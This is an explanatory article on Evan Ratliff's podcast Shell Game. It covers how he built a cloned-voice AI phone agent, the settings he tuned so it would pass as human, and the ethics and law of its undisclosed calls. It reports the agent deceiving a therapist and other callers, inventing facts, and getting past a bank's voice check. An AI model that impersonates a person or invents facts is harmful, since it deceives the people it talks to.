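# Evan Ratliff's AI voice clone in Shell Game, season one (2024): its purpose and how it was built

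## What Ratliff wanted to find out, and the rules he set

*Shell Game* is a podcast by the American journalist Evan Ratliff. Its first season, which ran for six episodes in July and August 2024, follows Ratliff as he clones his voice, connects it to a chatbot and a phone line, and has the clone make and answer calls as him. The calls went on for about six months, according to the show's introductory page. The clone spoke to customer service staff, telephone scammers, a therapist, colleagues, friends and family, and Ratliff did not warn most of these people beforehand.

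A voice clone is a synthetic copy of one person's voice that can speak any text, but someone still has to supply the text. Ratliff's first clone bored him because he could already say whatever he wanted without typing it out. The project became possible when he had a large language model (LLM) supply the words instead. An LLM is a system trained on text to predict what comes next, which enables it to carry on a conversation. He steered the LLM with a prompt, written instructions that set out who it is supposed to be and what it should do on a call. In one prompt, he told it roughly that it was Evan and was calling customer service about a problem of its choosing. The voice, LLM and phone line together make up a voice agent, which can carry on a call by itself.

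Ratliff got the voice from the cloning company ElevenLabs and the LLM from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. He improvised the phone link at first and later used a service called Vapi. On each turn of a conversation, speech-to-text software transcribes what the other person says. The LLM uses that transcript and the prompt to write a reply, which text-to-speech software reads aloud over the phone in the cloned voice. For most calls, Ratliff only clicked a button and collected the recording afterwards.

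Ratliff had been reporting on technology and crime for about two decades by then. He was a longtime contributor to *Wired*, co-hosted the *Longform* podcast, helped found the magazine *The Atavist*, and spent five years on *The Mastermind*, a book about the head of a criminal cartel. He was also known for making himself part of his stories. On 13 August 2009 he drove out of San Francisco and tried to disappear for a month, which he wrote about in *Wired* that November (Ratliff, *Writer Evan Ratliff Tried to Vanish*, 2009). According to CBS News' *A Disappearing Act*, he had earlier written about a person who faked their own death and felt that the piece didn't convey what disappearing was like. To understand it, he said, "I figured that I had to try it myself" (quoted in the blog post *How To Lose Yourself (Or Not) in 30 Days*, 2009).

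The magazine turned the attempt into a contest. According to KPBS's *Tracking A 'Missing' Man By Virtual Bread Crumbs* (2009), Ratliff would get $3,000 if he lasted 30 days, and anyone who found him and spoke the password, "fluke", would get $5,000. He had to go places and be public, online and off, rather than sit the month out in a tent. He did so as James Donald Gatz, with dyed hair and fake business cards, but readers found him.

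He brings this up in Shell Game's *Episode 1* (2024) and calls the voice project "sort of the opposite". In 2009 Ratliff went places in person under a false name while strangers tried to work out who he was. In 2024 the copies used his real name and voice to seek out other people, usually while he was somewhere else. Both projects used the same method, doing something to learn what it is like, and in both the method required lying.

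### The questions

Ratliff seems to have found his purpose after he started tinkering. He told the futures magazine FARSIGHT, in *is anyone there?*, that he no longer remembers how he got the idea of connecting a voice clone to ChatGPT and a phone. He had been tired of hearing about LLMs and could not see how to cover them as a journalist, but putting the parts together hooked him. He called his wife with the result, both of them laughed harder than they could remember, and the story "just emerged from playing with it". In Radiolab's *Shell Game* (2024), a public radio programme built around the podcast, he says simply that he wanted to know if he could do it.

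By the first episode, Ratliff had two larger questions. One is what it will do to people "when more and more of the people we encounter in the world aren't real". The other is what it will mean to have unreal versions of ourselves in circulation, especially "kind of lame versions". Because he includes lame versions, the project doesn't depend on how good the technology becomes. He argues that companies will put synthetic voices into adverts, phone lines and shops even if the voices never live up to the hype, so people will have to live with mediocre ones.

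Ratliff also uses the motto "Replicate myself before they replicate me." The worry behind it is mostly about work. In Shell Game's *Episode 5* (2024), he says that his book *The Mastermind* turned up in a database of books used to train several LLMs, which he compares to writing the training materials for your own replacement. He wanted to find out, on his own terms, how being replaced would feel. In Marketplace's *Can AI accurately simulate a human?* (2024), he said that he shared the fear about jobs and wanted to know what the technology could do right now.

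In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call in which a fake Joe Biden urged them to skip the primary. Deepfakes (synthetic audio or video that passes for a real person) were then the standard example of what could go wrong with AI. Ratliff told Radiolab that he was interested in those dangers too, but that people were spending little time on "the inevitable everyday interactions" with AI, a question that "at least needs equal focus". He therefore used his clone for calls such as a billing query, a therapy session and a work call, rather than to forge a politician's speech.

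He also believed he had to hurry. In the first episode he describes a "brief window" in which the technology is powerful but unformed and nobody is there to tell you not to try things. On Marketplace he spoke of a different window, saying that because most people could still detect the voices in many situations, there was time to decide where we want them and where to refuse them.

Reed Albergotti, the technology editor of the news site Semafor, doubted that this kind of journalism would age well. In *Journalist Evan Ratliff’s new podcast spotlights the deceptive power of AI*, Albergotti (2024) argued that journalism meant to raise the alarm about a technology often misses the real issues, because nobody knows yet what they will be, and that new developments would soon overtake Ratliff's experiment. This is a fair objection to any forecast drawn from the show. It has less force against the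 narrower aim of recording what an off-the-shelf voice agent could do in 2024 and how people treated it, because nobody could make that record later.

### How he made the show

The episodes came out on Tuesdays from 9 July to 13 August 2024, after a trailer on 2 July. The first is called "Quality Assurance", and the fifth, released on 6 August, is called "My Digital Twin". The season moves from strangers towards people Ratliff knows. It starts with customer service lines and goes on to scammers. The fourth episode is about therapy, the fifth about work, and the last about friends and family.

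Three people made the show: Ratliff as writer and host, Sophie Bridges as producer and editor, and Samantha Henig as executive producer. In April, Ratliff had talked to a friend's podcast company, Kaleidoscope, about making and distributing the series, but the team was in a hurry and chose to do both itself. He paid for the production with his own money and asked listeners for support. He states that the show had no relationship, financial or otherwise, with any company it mentions. He was not neutral about all of them, though, as he calls himself a big fan of Vapi. He also used the voice agent to interview one of Vapi's founders.

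Under Ratliff's rules for the recordings, all the calls are real, and the team did not cut silences or enhance the audio to make the agent sound more lifelike. Keeping the silences matters because the delay before each reply was one of the main things that gave the agent away, and a producer could have removed it with a few edits. Ratliff also kept AI out of the making of the show, apart from the calls themselves and a few passages in which the clone reads his lines as a demonstration. The customer service calls alone numbered in the dozens, and listeners hear only extracts that he and Bridges picked, so the series is good evidence that certain things happened but not of how often they did.

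### Deceiving people first

Ratliff acknowledged that this was not ordinary reporting. He told FARSIGHT that the basic ethical framework is to tell people you are a journalist and where you are from, and then ask your questions. Instead, he presented people with something that was supposed to be him, and had told some of them that he would be on the line himself. He and *Wired* had wrestled with the same problem in 2009, when his story required him to lie to everyone he met, and had decided that the lying was acceptable.

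To remedy this, he went back to people afterwards and asked their permission. He says they all called the idea insane but agreed to take part. Because the call has already happened by then, this kind of permission only gives people a say over the broadcast. Friends are also probably the easiest people to get it from.

The therapist had more at stake than the friends did. Ratliff found her through the online therapy service BetterHelp, paid roughly $90 a session and did not tell her she would be talking to an AI. When she noticed the odd delivery and the delays, she wondered whether her client was too anxious to speak and was typing answers for a bot to voice. She carried on because she did not want to drive him away from therapy. Ratliff appeared on video at the next session to explain and apologise. The therapist was unnerved but not angry, and did not want him to record that conversation.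 He withheld her real name.

Ratliff justified recording call-centre workers differently. The companies announce at the start that they record their calls, so he felt free to record them too. This is weak consent, because a worker who knows that the employer is recording has not agreed to appear in a podcast. He also chose these workers because their job more or less obliges them to keep talking, however odd the caller sounds. That obligation is also central to the criticism of him. Some reviewers called the show mean-spirited for tricking low-paid workers, and Ratliff partly concedes the point in the first episode, saying that the calls "started to feel a little bit mean" and that he was wasting people's time on the job. He then moved on to spammers and scammers, whose time he did not mind wasting.

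When FARSIGHT raised this criticism with him, he accepted it as valid but said he did not feel bad about it. He said the worker had spent two minutes with what seemed to be a difficult customer whose account was not in the system, and had probably taken ten calls that day from real people screaming. He doubted that the calls had harmed or traumatised anyone, and noted that the complaint came mostly from listeners who stopped after the first episode. He is probably right about the harm, but his answer does not address the other half of the complaint, that these workers were the people least free to hang up.

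### Whether the calls were legal

On 8 February 2024, while Ratliff was still getting his system to work, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone calls in the United States, released a ruling on AI voices, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024). The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 already restricted calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice", and the FCC confirmed that this includes AI-generated voices, clones among them. A caller who uses one therefore needs the prior express consent of the person called, unless there is an emergency or an exemption applies. Ratliff tells his listeners that the ruling made all AI robocalls illegal, "Period", and the FCC gave its own news release a headline to that effect. The day after the ruling, the law firm Wiley pointed out in *FCC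 Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024) that, despite the headline, such calls are legal but subject to a range of restrictions.

The FCC's ruling could apply even to one journalist calling people he knows, because it counted either an automatic dialler or an artificial or recorded message as enough to make a call a robocall. A single call in an artificial voice therefore qualifies. This is broader than the ordinary meaning of mass dialling, which the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) follows when it describes a robocall as an automatic dialler delivering an artificial or recorded message. The FCC also ruled out any exception for technology that purports to be the equivalent of a live agent, which describes fairly exactly what Ratliff had built.

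He had the voice agent call an old friend, a partner at an Atlanta law firm, with the question. The friend thought Ratliff was probably not breaking the law, since he was not selling anything, but should be careful. As the friend recalled it, the Act imposes strict liability, so a caller is liable even if he did not know he had dialled a mobile phone. This was informal advice, and the reassurance looks weaker than the warning. Under the ruling, callers need consent whether or not they are selling something, and telemarketers have extra duties, such as getting consent in writing and offering a way to opt out.

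The restrictions cover home lines, mobile numbers and certain other categories, so Ratliff's unannounced calls to friends' mobiles are the most likely to have needed consent. It is less clear whether the restrictions cover calls to a company's service desk. They do not apply to his agent when scammers called it, because the Act does not cover technology that answers incoming calls. The FCC stated this in an August proposal with almost the same title as the ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), which would also require callers to disclose an AI voice at the start of each call. Ratliff's practice of asking for consent afterwards does not satisfy the law where it applies, because consent must come before the call.

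The consent rule was still in force in autumn 2026. In September the FCC invited comments on a request from the Club for Growth, a conservative group, for a waiver that would let political callers use AI voices to reach mobile phones without consent (the FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026)). Swenson (2026), in *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*, reported that a decision could come as early as late October. On 20 October The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026) still listed the request as pending. The waiver would cover noncommercial political calls, so it would not help a journalist with a voice clone. A change that Wiley reports in *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes* may be more relevant, since calls that sell nothing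 would seem to count as informational.

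## Early 2024: cloning the voice and connecting it to a phone

Ratliff first used his cloned voice for a prank. He typed a message saying he was running late, played the clone's reading of it into a friend's voicemail ("order me a Manhattan if you get there before me"), and told the friend what he had done when he arrived. He told the podcast Part Time Genius when the show came out that he had deliberately stood around the corner for about five minutes so that he could leave the message.

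The joke soon stopped being funny, and Ratliff started to wonder whether the clone could hold a phone conversation without him. Unlike a voicemail, a call would require the clone to respond to another person.

Ratliff gives two different dates for his first attempts at voice cloning. In *Quality Assurance*, the July 2024 opener of Shell Game, he says he made his first clone about six months earlier, so around January. But he told FARSIGHT that he had tried voice cloning a couple of years before he began the podcast, and that it mostly sounded like a robot trying to impersonate you. His interview with Part Time Genius largely reconciles the two accounts. Before OpenAI announced ChatGPT, he had wanted to use voice cloning in an earlier podcast series, *Persona*, but the results sounded so computer-generated that he gave up and told the story of a French-Israeli phone scammer instead. The January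 clone was probably the first one he thought good enough to use.

### How the two kinds of clone work

ElevenLabs' *Voice cloning* explains that the company's software finds patterns in a person's recordings, such as the resonances that give the voice its colour and the rhythm and melody of the speech. The software then uses these patterns to steer a model that can already turn any text into speech, so the clone can say things the person never said.

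Ratliff started with an instant clone, which cost $5 a month and needed a few minutes of audio. Each time the speech model generates a sentence, it adjusts its output to match this sample, but the model itself doesn't change. ElevenLabs calls this an educated guess, because the model fills in whatever the sample lacks from the other voices in its training data. This works well for many voices, but less well for very unusual ones or for accents that were rare in the training data. The clone can also be less accurate when it has to speak very differently from the sample, such as when it has to produce an angry outburst from a sample of calm narration.

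Extra audio does little to improve an instant clone. ElevenLabs' *Instant Voice Cloning* recommends one to two minutes and warns that more than three can make the result worse. The company accepts as little as ten seconds in total, which fits Ratliff's remark that a few seconds were already enough for a decent clone in 2024.

The professional clone cost Ratliff $20 a month and needed at least half an hour of audio. To make this kind of clone, ElevenLabs fine-tunes a model that can already speak, training it further on one person's recordings. This changes the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, so the voice becomes part of the model.

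More audio helps because training depends on repetition. In two minutes of speech, a person might ask one question and trail off once, so the model can't distinguish a habit from an accident. Over two hours, the same habits recur in many different sentences, and training can pick out what stays constant. ElevenLabs recommends at least 30 minutes of audio in *Professional Voice Cloning* and says that two to three hours give the most accurate clone.

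The recordings also have to be clean, because the model learns any room echo or fridge hum along with the voice. Ratliff had hosted three podcasts over a dozen years and had hours of recordings of himself speaking into a good microphone in a quiet room. He uploaded a few hours of these, and a couple of hours later he got an email saying that his voice was ready. (ElevenLabs now usually quotes three to six hours, depending on the queue.) Few people have such an archive, and many of those who do are broadcasters or podcasters who have already put much of it online.

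Ratliff trained his clone on recordings of himself hosting a podcast, which may have been a drawback because he used it for phone calls, where people talk quite differently. ElevenLabs advises customers to upload speech in the style they want the clone to use, because it copies the delivery as well as the voice.

ElevenLabs, which sells the clones, describes its more expensive professional version as "virtually indistinguishable from the original voice". Ratliff considers his professional clones much better than the instant one, but he said in Clearer Thinking's *What happens when your co-workers are AIs?* (2026) that people could often tell very quickly that even the better ones were AI. The voice may not have been the reason, since a strange answer or a long pause can also reveal an AI agent.

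His prices match other sources, apart from some rounding. A journalist at GZERO Media paid $22 in 2024 for the plan that included professional cloning. *How to Train an AI Voice Model (2026)* (2026), from the publisher Dupple, reports that the plan still cost $22 in October 2026. A tutorial by AI Productivity also gives $22 for that plan, and $5 for the one with instant cloning. The GZERO journalist's plan also included about two hours of generated speech a month, which is plenty for voicemail jokes but too little for an agent that is on the phone all day.

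### What the consent checks can prevent

Ratliff said on Clearer Thinking that to make an instant clone of someone's voice, a customer ticks a box stating that they have the person's consent to use it. Asked whether anything stops people from cloning public figures this way, he answered, "No, nothing. I mean conscience, I guess."

A tick-box can't stop anyone who is willing to lie, but it does remove the excuse of not knowing the rule. ElevenLabs also says that it can trace all audio from its models back to the user responsible. Tracing helps after the audio has been used, but only if somebody has kept a recording and suspects where it came from, which may not be true of someone who has just had a two-minute call from a fake relative.

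The check for a professional clone is stricter. Shell Game's sixth episode, *The Future Isn't Real* (2024), includes this check, when Ratliff helps a relative make a professional clone. ElevenLabs displays a sentence and gives the speaker 15 seconds to read it aloud. The relative's sentence, which Ratliff calls grandiose, began "I believe that we are fundamentally the same". The software then compares the reading with the uploaded recordings and approves the clone if the voices match. ElevenLabs earlier described the check as allowing ten seconds and, after a failed first try, four more attempts before a manual review.

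Ratliff already had good recordings of this relative, and under the tick-box system he could have cloned the voice from them alone. For the professional clone, the relative had to read a sentence shown on the screen. Old recordings are very unlikely to contain that sentence, so the check blocks the most obvious abuse, which is uploading a stranger's interviews or videos.

ElevenLabs concedes, however, that verification can't guarantee that a recording belongs to the person making the request, only that this person was present and taking part. Matching voices is also a weak test of identity now that clones are good. Ratliff told Clearer Thinking that after the first season his own clone got past the voice recognition on his bank account. The bank's system is not ElevenLabs' system, so this doesn't show that a clone could pass the cloning check.

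ElevenLabs still runs the stricter check in late 2026. Customers can make professional clones only of their own voices, even if another person consents to being cloned. That person has to create and verify the clone on a separate account and can then share it through a private link. Anyone who fails every verification attempt can try again after 24 hours or ask support for help.

ElevenLabs is less clear about instant clones. In *Voice cloning*, it says that both kinds of clone include a voice verification step, but its instructions in *Instant Voice Cloning* don't include one. The customer uploads audio, ticks a box to confirm having the right and the consent to clone the voice, and clicks to save. *Clone your voice in every language, in minutes* mentions the spoken check only for professional clones. The tick-box is probably still the only check for instant clones, because the instructions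 are the better guide to what customers encounter.

This leaves the stronger protection on the product an impostor needs least, because a short call to a worried parent doesn't require studio quality. Impostors can also use other cloning tools. Ratliff says that many of these have no controls at all, and that several AI phone companies now offer their own cloning, often behind a similar tick-box.

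Ratliff would have passed both checks honestly, because he was cloning his own voice with his own consent. The checks protect the owner of a voice from impostors, but they don't protect the person who answers the phone, whom Ratliff was deceiving.

### The first phone link

After cloning his voice, Ratliff still needed a way to generate what it said and a way to connect it to a phone line. At first he couldn't work out how to do either. Then he found a browser plug-in, which he describes on Part Time Genius as one man's tool for making ChatGPT speak in an ElevenLabs voice. He adapted it and connected it to a phone line, which let him call people with his clone.

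Ratliff doesn't name the plug-in, but a free Chrome extension from GBAtemp shows how such a tool works. It adds a small box to the ChatGPT web page. Speech recognition turns the user's spoken words into text for ChatGPT, and a synthetic voice reads the reply aloud. The extension could use ElevenLabs voices, and an update in December 2023, just before he started, fixed a fault so that cloned voices would work with all of ElevenLabs' speech models.

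A plug-in of this kind is designed for someone using a microphone and speakers. Ratliff needed it to work over the phone, so he used audio-routing software, which feeds the sound from one program into another as if it came from a microphone. The software presumably sent the other person's voice from the phone line to the browser, and the clone's spoken reply back to the phone line.

None of these parts was made to work with the others. Ratliff told FARSIGHT that he spent a few weeks trying to get the system working, and he says in the first episode that he lost hours on message boards. He calls the result a kludge, an engineers' word for something cobbled together that barely works.

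It worked well enough that he started using it to call his wife regularly. She knew about the clone, but not when it would call, and she recognised it at once. According to his interview with Clearer Thinking, the first of these calls still used the instant clone. In the episode he explains the professional clone before the phone link, so a listener could easily assume he built them in that order.

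Two of the early calls show the problems with using a chatbot that OpenAI designed for people reading a screen. In one, a customer service worker asked the agent to verify its first and last name and heard "You've reached the current usage cap for GPT-4", followed by an offer to continue with the default model or try again after 10:50 p.m. OpenAI limited how many messages a customer could send to GPT-4, its best model at the time, within a set period. Every turn in a phone conversation counts as a message, even "yes" or "one moment", so a call with many short replies could reach the limit quickly. On a web page, such a notice clearly comes from the site, but the plug-in evidently treated it as a reply from the chatbot and had Ratliff's cloned voice read it out.

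The other call was to his wife, about taking the children sledding. The agent offered to check the weather and, a moment later, reported "a decent snow cover". She then asked whether the Taylor Swift film was streaming. The agent again promised to look it up, but then said it could not perform live searches "in this simulated environment". It added that in a real scenario she would check her streaming service or search online.

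This failure came from the LLM itself. It was prompted to be Evan talking to his wife, and it seems to have responded as if it were writing a role-play for someone at a keyboard. When the scene called for a search it couldn't do, it added an out-of-character note for that person. In a chat window, the note would have been helpful, and more honest than the weather report, which the LLM had apparently made up. But the text-to-speech software read the note to Evan's wife, the only person listening, in the same voice as the dialogue.

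Ratliff could try to use his prompt to keep the LLM in character, but no prompt could have removed the usage notice, because the LLM had not written it. To get rid of such notices, he had to stop running his calls through a website.

The notice is also the best evidence of which model he was using, since it shows that he had been on GPT-4 up to that point in the call. On Clearer Thinking in February 2026, however, he recalled that the first call to his wife ran on "probably GPT-3". He was unsure and speaking two years later, but he may not have been far wrong. ChatGPT's default model in early 2024 was GPT-3.5, so he may have made that first call on it, or switched to it whenever he reached the cap.

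By July he had switched to GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May, according to Semafor. When Semafor's technology editor interviewed the clone that month, it said that it ran on GPT-3. That answer isn't good evidence of which model he used, because an LLM can't reliably identify its own version unless it has been given that information, and the clone also invented titles for the podcast's episodes in the same interview.

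## Spring 2024: rebuilding the clone on a calling platform

After a couple of months with the kludge, Ratliff discovered that several start-ups already sold what he had been trying to build. A calling platform joins a voice, an LLM and a phone number into a voice agent and runs the calls on its own servers. It needs no chat website, so the clone has no website notices to read out. He tried Retell AI, Bland AI, Synthflow AI, Air AI and Vapi, and settled on Vapi. In the first episode of Shell Game, he explains that Vapi had the combination of features he wanted and that the YouTubers most serious about voice agents seemed to favour it. He also built a clone on Retell AI, which talks by phone with a Vapi clone in Shell Game's *Conversations With Myself* (2024).

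These companies mainly serve call centres and other businesses that handle a lot of phone calls, and Ratliff got the same tools as those customers. He could buy as many phone numbers as he liked, attach an agent to each, and have them all make and take calls at once. Shortly after each call, Vapi gave him a recording and a transcript.

Ratliff let the clone call customer service from his real number because it seemed more realistic. He didn't want angry scammers to have that number, so he got a new one from Vapi for calls with them.

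### One sentence through the system

In one of the scam calls, a man selling a fake hospital plan asks, "How old are you?" The phone line carries the sound to Vapi, where speech-to-text software turns it into text. Vapi detects that the man has finished speaking and sends the text to the LLM, along with Ratliff's prompt and the conversation so far. The LLM writes "I'm 45 years old." ElevenLabs' text-to-speech software turns that sentence into sound in Ratliff's voice, and the phone line carries it back to the man.

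Vapi's *Core Models* describes the transcriber, the LLM and the voice as three modules that customers can swap for other companies' products. Vapi coordinates them. According to an early version of Vapi's *Orchestration Models*, this included managing interruptions and turn-taking, placing servers close together, and streaming, in which each module passes on its output piece by piece so that the voice can start speaking a reply while the LLM is still writing the rest.

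The LLM receives and produces only text. Ratliff says in Shell Game's *Me and My Scammer* (2024) that the agent is "not really hearing anything". When one clone phoned another and apologised for the noise of a coffee shop, the second replied that it could hear the first just fine, though its LLM had received only a sentence that mentioned noise. For the same reason, neither clone could tell that they had the same voice.

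Text also loses the speaker's tone, so a sarcastic "great" and a sincere one reach the LLM as the same word. Vapi now runs a separate model that detects emotion in the caller's voice and passes the result to the LLM, but Ratliff doesn't mention using anything like it in 2024.

### The delay before each reply

All this processing takes time. Ratliff says that people usually leave 200 to 500 milliseconds between speakers, while a voice agent could take up to 3,000. Three seconds of silence sounds odd on the phone. It also leads the agent and the other person to talk over each other, because the person says "Hello?" to check the line just as the agent starts its reply.

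With advice from YouTube and the chat service Discord, Ratliff cut the delay to between 800 and 1,200 milliseconds "on a good day". That was too slow for quick banter but, in his view, "good enough to pass". Even 800 milliseconds was well over the upper end of the human range. According to Vapi's *Speech Latency Solutions* (2025), delay starts to affect users at 500 milliseconds.

Ratliff doesn't break his figures down by stage. Twilio, which sells phone connections to software developers, gives a rough idea of how long each stage takes in *A Guide to Core Latency in AI Voice Agents (Cascaded Edition)*. Its benchmarks are for a straightforward agent as of November 2025. They are planning figures, not measurements of Ratliff's agent, and the totals are simple sums.

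| Stage | Target (ms) | Upper limit (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Speech-to-text | 350 | 500 |
| LLM, until its first piece of text | 375 | 750 |
| Text-to-speech, until its first sound | 100 | 250 |
| Total | 825 | 1,500 |

The caller's wait is longer than these totals, because sound takes time to travel and the system has to decide whether the caller has finished speaking, a decision engineers call endpointing. The simplest method is to wait for a fixed period of silence, but a short wait cuts people off when they pause to think, and a long one delays every reply. The current version of Vapi's *Orchestration Models* says Vapi instead uses a model that considers the caller's tone and words.

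Vapi's *How voice-to-voice latency works in voice agents* warns that the total latency Vapi shows customers leaves out endpointing and travel time. If Ratliff took his 800-millisecond figure from a similar display in 2024, the people he called waited longer than that for a reply.

The LLM is often the slowest part of the system, and more capable models usually take longer to start replying. Ratliff could choose between GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and, from May, GPT-4o. The older, smaller GPT-3.5 would normally save time but give weaker answers. By July he had switched to GPT-4o, which OpenAI had designed to be faster than GPT-4 and at least as capable.

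Scripts can also reduce the delay. Some platforms let customers set up a decision tree, in which each kind of answer leads to its own prepared line. A rival voice agent selling health insurance called Ratliff's clone several times, and he thought it sounded better partly because it worked this way. His clone had to talk to whoever called, about anything, so no tree could cover its conversations.

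### Settings that make an agent sound human

Ratliff could also adjust how the agent talked. Each setting copied some habit of human speech, and each could go wrong.

LLMs tend to write formal sentences, so Vapi offered a function that adds "um" and "uh" to the agent's speech. Customers could ask for these fillers in the prompt instead, but Vapi warns that changing a prompt can alter the agent's behaviour in unintended ways. The function uses a separate model to add them as the text is streamed. Fillers make a stiff voice sound more relaxed, but the rest of the reply remains just as formal.

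**Back-channelling** is saying "yeah" or "mm-hmm" while someone else is talking to show that you are following. Vapi could have the agent do this too, but a badly timed cue can throw the speaker off. In one call between two clones, an "uh-huh" comes straight after the question "how's your family doing?", where it makes no sense.

Retell AI offered background noise from a coffee shop, and Vapi offered noise from an office. The noise makes the call more realistic and covers some of the silence while the agent prepares its reply, but it is a short recording on a loop. Ratliff recognised the insurance seller as an AI partly because the same background voices repeated, about every 20 seconds by his estimate. He also forgot to turn off the office noise when his clone interviewed Nikhil Gupta, one of Vapi's founders, and he thinks this helped Gupta spot the agent so quickly.

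The **interruption threshold** is the number of words the other person has to say before the agent stops talking. Ratliff set it at two to three because he didn't want his clone to lecture people. The insurance seller's agent seemed to have a much higher threshold and carried on with its pitch whatever the clone said. With a low threshold, though, a listener who is only being polite can silence the agent. In *Agent Gets Interrupted by Filler Words During User Conversation*, a Vapi customer complains that callers' "hmm" and "okay" keep stopping the agent mid-sentence. Counting words can't solve this, because a real interruption can be one word ("stop") and a sign of attention can be three ("oh yeah, okay"). Vapi now says it uses a model to distinguish the two, and that it keeps track of where the agent broke off so that the LLM can take into account what the caller didn't hear.

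**Temperature** controls how randomly the LLM chooses words. The LLM gives each possible next word a score, and the software divides the scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. If one word scores two points higher than another, it is about 55 times as likely to be chosen at a temperature of 0.5 (e⁴), but less than three times as likely at 2 (e¹). At 0.1, it is chosen over the other practically every time.

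Ratliff's agent had its temperature set to 0.1, which probably contributed to his clones' recurring bland small talk. After his producer, Sophie Bridges, found the setting, he raised it to 2, the maximum. The agent got through a greeting and the start of a sentence, then produced a stream of word fragments while the clone on the other end asked if it was still there. An LLM chooses from tens of thousands of words and word pieces, and at a high temperature the many unlikely ones have a substantial combined probability. Each strange choice becomes part of the text the LLM uses to predict the next word, so the reply soon becomes incoherent. Ratliff lowered the temperature to about 0.5, which produced coherent speech, and tried to make the conversation livelier through the prompt instead.

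### From one-line prompts to an autobiography

His first prompts, such as the one for customer service calls, were a single line. Later he split them into two sets of instructions. One covered behaviour and told the agent to be concise, talk like a human and not repeat itself. The other described its role on a particular call, such as Evan Ratliff phoning a friend for a chat. He could then change the role for each call without rewriting the rules on how to speak.

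He added some instructions in response to particular failures. In the early calls, the agent sometimes switched sides and talked like the customer service representative, so he told it not to. He couldn't work out why this happened. One likely reason is that OpenAI trains its chatbots to be helpful assistants, which makes them more likely to say "How can I help you?" than to complain. If he gave an agent a script, he had to tell it to wait for answers, or it would talk through them. And because he hadn't given his clones a way to hang up, two of them spent five minutes saying goodbye to each other.

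For work calls, Ratliff's prompts became more like a journalist's interview notes. Before the interview with Gupta, he gave the agent the same mix of questions and bullet points that he would have written for himself. He told Radiolab that this took no longer than preparing to do the interview in person, and that the LLM generally stuck closely to anything resembling a script. The agent covered most of the ground he would have covered in 15 minutes, but it missed chances to ask follow-up questions.

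A prompt can set out a role, but the LLM still had to make up most of Ratliff's life. In Shell Game's *Take a Deep Breath* (2024), he says that retraining an LLM on his life would have cost tens of millions of dollars, though that is closer to the price of building one from scratch. He instead used a knowledge base, a cheaper method that Vapi introduced a couple of months after he joined. It is a document attached to the agent. When the other person speaks, the system looks for relevant passages in the document and gives them to the LLM before it replies. The LLM doesn't change, unlike the speech model behind his professional voice clone.

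Businesses were supposed to use the feature for calendars and product details. Ratliff instead wrote an autobiography of about 8,000 words, in which he tried to be as honest as possible about private matters as well as the main events of his life. He uploaded it to a start-up he knew almost nothing about, "against any better judgment" he had developed as a technology journalist.

Ratliff had written the autobiography for the clone's therapy sessions, but he left it attached for other calls, with an instruction to share private information only with close friends. This was a weak safeguard because a prompt instruction influences what the LLM writes but doesn't guarantee that it will withhold private information. The LLM also had to judge from a transcript who counted as a close friend. Giving the agent a second, less personal document for calls to everyone else would have been safer. For press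 interviews, he did add a document with rough summaries of the episodes, but the autobiography seems to have stayed attached.

### What it cost

Ratliff paid for each call by the minute, on top of the monthly fee for the voice. He says the scam calls cost "just a few bucks" but doesn't make clear whether he means each call, each day or all of them together. He gives no total for the six months.

The best evidence for the price of a call comes from the following year, 2025, when Vapi's support service quoted a platform fee of 5 cents a minute, plus other companies' charges at cost and $2 a month for a phone number. A customer posting as modern-teal listed the bills for seven calls on an agent that used GPT-4o and the customer's own ElevenLabs account. The four calls under a minute cost 14 to 21 cents a minute, and the three longer ones cost 27 to 30 cents a minute. Longer calls probably cost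 more per minute because the LLM reprocesses the whole conversation on every turn.

A ten-minute call can be reconstructed from these figures, in the absence of a full set of 2024 prices:

- Vapi and the services it bills for, at 27 to 30 cents a minute: $2.70 to $3.00.
- The cloned voice: about 90 cents. A $22 ElevenLabs plan with two hours of speech works out at roughly 18 cents a minute, and the agent might speak for half the call.
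- The phone line: 14 cents, at the 1.4 cents a minute that Realconnecter, in *Vapi number cost*, reports paying Twilio.

This adds up to between $3.70 and $4.10. It could be too low, since none of the bills is for a call longer than five minutes. Prices may also have changed between 2024 and 2025. But the estimate is roughly in line with Ratliff's "few bucks", if he meant a single long call.

His own time was worth far more. He spent a couple of weeks adjusting the Vapi agent before using it seriously, on top of the weeks he had already spent on the kludge. The platform saved him from being on the phone, but he still had to write the prompts and the autobiography, and listen to hours of recordings.

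### The same build in 2026

While Ratliff was making the show, the companies he relied on were waiting for OpenAI to release a speech-to-speech model, which it had announced in May 2024. This kind of model takes in and produces sound directly, so it can respond to tone of voice and avoids the delays of passing text from one program to the next. Gupta told Ratliff that "everyone is kind of holding their breath" for its release. Developers got access in October 2024, according to Neowin's *OpenAI unveils gpt-realtime, its most advanced and cheaper Speech-to-Speech model* (2025), two months after the last episode.

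A newer OpenAI model, GPT-Live-1, released to developers on 10 September 2026, can listen and speak at the same time. According to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), it works on phone calls, responds to interruptions as they happen, and can pass harder questions to a separate text model while the conversation continues. The language-learning company Speak found that GPT-Live-1 interrupted learners almost 80% less than earlier turn-based systems. The model therefore does much of what Ratliff had tried to achieve with an interruption threshold and a back-channelling switch.

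However, developers who want a custom voice for GPT-Live-1 have to apply through OpenAI's sales team. Someone repeating Ratliff's experiment would probably still use the older chain of speech-to-text, LLM and text-to-speech, because it accepts a cloned voice from ElevenLabs. That chain has also become faster. Twilio's 825-millisecond target, which it calls a starting benchmark for a basic agent, is close to the best Ratliff managed after weeks of tuning, though the two figures may not measure exactly the same thing.

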